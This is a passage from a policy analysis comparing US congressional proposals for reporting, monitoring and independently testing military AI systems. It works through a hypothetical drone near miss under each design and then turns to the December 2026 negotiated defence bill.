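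The House design covers AI systems in general rather than weapons specifically. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix problems in developing, testing, buying, deploying and operating AI across the department.

This is broader than the Senate repository because it would also cover faults that testers find before fielding and faults in systems unrelated to weapons, such as logistics programs. The breadth is useful, since different systems may use the same commercial model. If a language model invents part numbers in a warehouse, the people who use it to summarise intelligence should probably know.

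The House programme also includes remediation. Kelly's bill requires the repository to produce findings and the briefing to Congress to cover corrective actions, but it assigns nobody to carry out those actions.

The drawback is that the programme may favour security flaws over ordinary errors. The House Armed Services Committee placed it among its cybersecurity provisions, and "vulnerability" usually means a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Cybersecurity staff may respond quickly to poisoned training data but slowly when a model mistakes buses for armoured vehicles and no attacker is involved. Rules that listed ordinary errors as reportable would prevent this.

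Protecting people who disclose problems matters at least as much here as in the Senate design. A programme that covers development and procurement needs reports from engineers and contract managers, and some of those reports would embarrass their employers or superiors. MeriTalk's summary does not cover the terms of protection, the deadlines or who would have to report.

### One near miss under each design

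Suppose the imaginary brigade's drones receive a new recognition model on 1 March. On 10 March, in low evening sun, the software marks a school bus as an armoured vehicle. The operator sees children getting off and rejects the mark, and nobody fires.

As Kelly drafted it, the Senate bill would require the brigade to report the event. A reluctant commander might argue that the software only recommended the bus and did not "select" it, but the event was a near miss either way. The repository's staff would be the first outsiders to learn of it. The bill sets no deadline for the report, so they might hear the next day or the next month, depending on the Secretary's procedures. Other brigades would learn of it if the staff judged the finding worth sending out. Congress might not hear until September, and then only if the case was part of a trend.

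After that, the bill would not require anyone to do anything about the model. The brigade could keep using it, and the manufacturer would have no duty to fix it.

Under the House design, the near miss would count as a problem arising from operation, so the programme's staff would have to track it, analyse it and make sure it is remedied. That would be a better outcome, provided the report reaches them. MeriTalk's summary leaves out who would have to send the report and how soon. The remedy could be anything from a retrained model to a line in the user guide.

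Both designs could do something that the brigade cannot do alone. Suppose 40 brigades use the model, and each sees this mistake about once every 80 days. In the first month, about 69% of the brigades would not see it at all, and only about 5% would see it twice and have a reason to suspect a pattern. Across all 40, there would be 15 cases on average. If operators reported only one in five, a central office would still get three reports on average, and would have an 80% chance of getting at least two. (These figures assume that the mistakes are independent.)

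The office could not calculate an error rate from the reports alone, because it wouldn't know how many buses the software had marked correctly. A rise in reports might mean that the model had got worse, or that one brigade had started filling in the forms. Engineers could use the reports to decide what to investigate, but the office would need the brigades' logs to count the correct markings.

The bills set much shorter deadlines for reporting some other incidents. Under the committee's bill, a large AI contractor that discovered an acute national security risk, such as the theft of a model, would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary, who would then have seven days to notify Congress. Gillibrand's bill has similar deadlines for theft and tampering, and gives contractors seven days to report worrying model behaviour. A single case of a model mistaking a school bus for a target would probably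 not qualify under either bill, so Congress might not hear about it for six months.

### What would make the duty more than paperwork

A legal duty to monitor is still a procedural safeguard, because it specifies who has to watch a system. A unit could comply by appointing a monitoring officer and providing a screen, even if the officer ignored it.

Money is the first thing that could change this. The bills by Gillibrand, Schiff and Kelly authorise no particular sum for monitoring or for a repository. The repository would be cheap, since three or four analysts could handle 3,000 reports a year if each took two hours. Finding out what a sample of marked objects really was would cost far more, and a unit short of people would drop that work first. Schiff's bill would at least require a yearly report on the hardware and software that the Pentagon lacks for tracing and auditing its AI, which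 Congress could then decide to fund.

It also matters which office each bill puts in charge. Kelly's bill gives the repository to "the Secretary", which in practice means whichever office the Secretary picks. Schiff's names the director of operational testing, who does not buy or operate the weapons. The committee's bill gives approvals to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering or a designee, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, while Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to agree. The committee's version would be faster, but the same under secretary set up the board whose job is to remove barriers to AI, and a designee could be fairly junior.

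Kelly's bill would bar any weapon that can attack without human supervision from entering service until the director of operational testing had certified it. As part of the review, an independent team would have to try to fool the system. This is the strongest independent check in any of the bills. But the director's office has lost many of its staff, so it would have to delay weapons or review them less closely.

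Testers and investigators also need the data, which the Air Force has not always received from its suppliers. Schiff's bill would require technology and data sources that cleared personnel can audit. The firm that sells a targeting program often did not build the model inside it, and the committee's bill would let the Secretary require a large contractor to obtain information from the company that developed its model.

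Even with good access, officials need to measure the right things. The committee would require yearly briefings on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, covering the number of users, the length of their prompts, how often they return and which models they prefer. The specified measures do not include how often the answers are wrong. A separate briefing, due yearly from March 2028 to 2030, looks more useful because it would cover how far the department can monitor AI in operational use for manipulation or malfunction in real time.

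Schiff's bill has the harshest consequence when a system fails. About a year after enactment, the Secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system if he could not attest that it complied with the main requirements. But the plan for fixing that system must include any justification for its "continued use" in the meantime. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, and a department that wanted to keep using a system would rely on the second.

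Congress could instead withhold travel money, which is milder and may work better. Another section of the committee's bill would hold back a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the Pentagon delivered seven plans, reports and briefings on security in Asia and the Pacific, one of which was due in December 2024. Senators could also withhold travel money until the Pentagon delivered a report on monitoring. This would not endanger any operation, and officials would notice the limits on their travel.

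### The arguments for and against

Supporters mostly argue that oversight helps the military adopt AI. Coons and Reed call human oversight the foundation of adoption, "not a brake" on it, and their bill would direct the Pentagon to use AI as much as practicable. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) put more weight on safety, ethics and legal obligations when it urged Congress in October to include guardrails in the defence act.

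A statute's permanence is probably a better argument than either. A secretary can rewrite a directive or let a council stop meeting, but cannot set aside a statute, and nor can the Barrier Removal Board. A statute would also give Congress's auditors a firm standard to test the department against, instead of the memorandum they have had so far.

The first objection to these proposals is delay, and some of them would be slow. Gillibrand's would ban autonomous weapons outside a list of exceptions, such as supervised defences against missile attacks. To permit any other autonomous weapon, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would lapse after three years. This process might work for a few major weapons, but it could not keep up with dozens of cheap drones that change every few months.

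The duties to monitor and keep records would cause little delay, but they would take staff time. A force short of analysts might have to choose between checking old targets and finding new ones, and in a war it would be tempted to always choose the new ones. A sensible law would let a commander postpone some checks in an emergency, but require the commander to sign for the decision and set a date for completing the checks.

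Secrecy is a harder problem, because an enemy who broke into a central repository would learn more than from any captured drone. Kelly's bill makes the repository subject to the usual classification rules and keeps the briefings to Congress classified. But tight restrictions could defeat the repository's purpose if they prevent a neighboring brigade from reading a warning. The staff could circulate short alerts that describe the conditions to watch for and keep the underlying cases in a restricted file.

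The wording of both bills is open to criticism. Kelly's bill requires retesting after a "significant" software update, and Schiff's requires new approval after changes that "materially differ" from the approved system, but neither sets a numerical threshold for these terms. Schiff's exception for urgent missile defence also lists "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters probably meant defences against drones, but the literal wording covers the drones themselves. The Pentagon could clarify much of this in its regulations, for instance by treating an update as significant if the new model's outputs differed from the old one's on more than 1% of a fixed set of test images.

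The Coons-Reed summary has a similar problem. The bill it describes would require a manual override until AI reaches a reliability "comparable to manned systems". To apply that test, the Pentagon would have to measure how often people make mistakes at the same task, which would be useful even without the requirement.

Someone who thinks software should never choose which people to kill could object from the other direction, because a law that better documents the practice does little for them. The Arms Control Association noted that the committee's text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described Kelly's provision as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force, but his bill requires supervision only "when appropriate given system design",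 so a designer could build a weapon for which supervision was never appropriate.

### The negotiated text of December 2026

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee released a negotiated text that draws on its own bill and the one the House had passed. The House published a version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled everything.

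It is not yet clear whether the AI provisions survived. The Senate committee's announcement does not mention AI, and there is no reliable account yet of whether the negotiators kept, changed or dropped the incident repository, the House reporting programme, or the duties to train operators and monitor systems.

The contents list of the House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a section on the deputy directors of operational testing and the "availability of annual reports". That section may be a response to the Pentagon's removal of the testing office's reports from its website. The list also includes a "test and evaluation repository", which, judging by its title, would hold material from tests, unlike the repository for incidents in the field.
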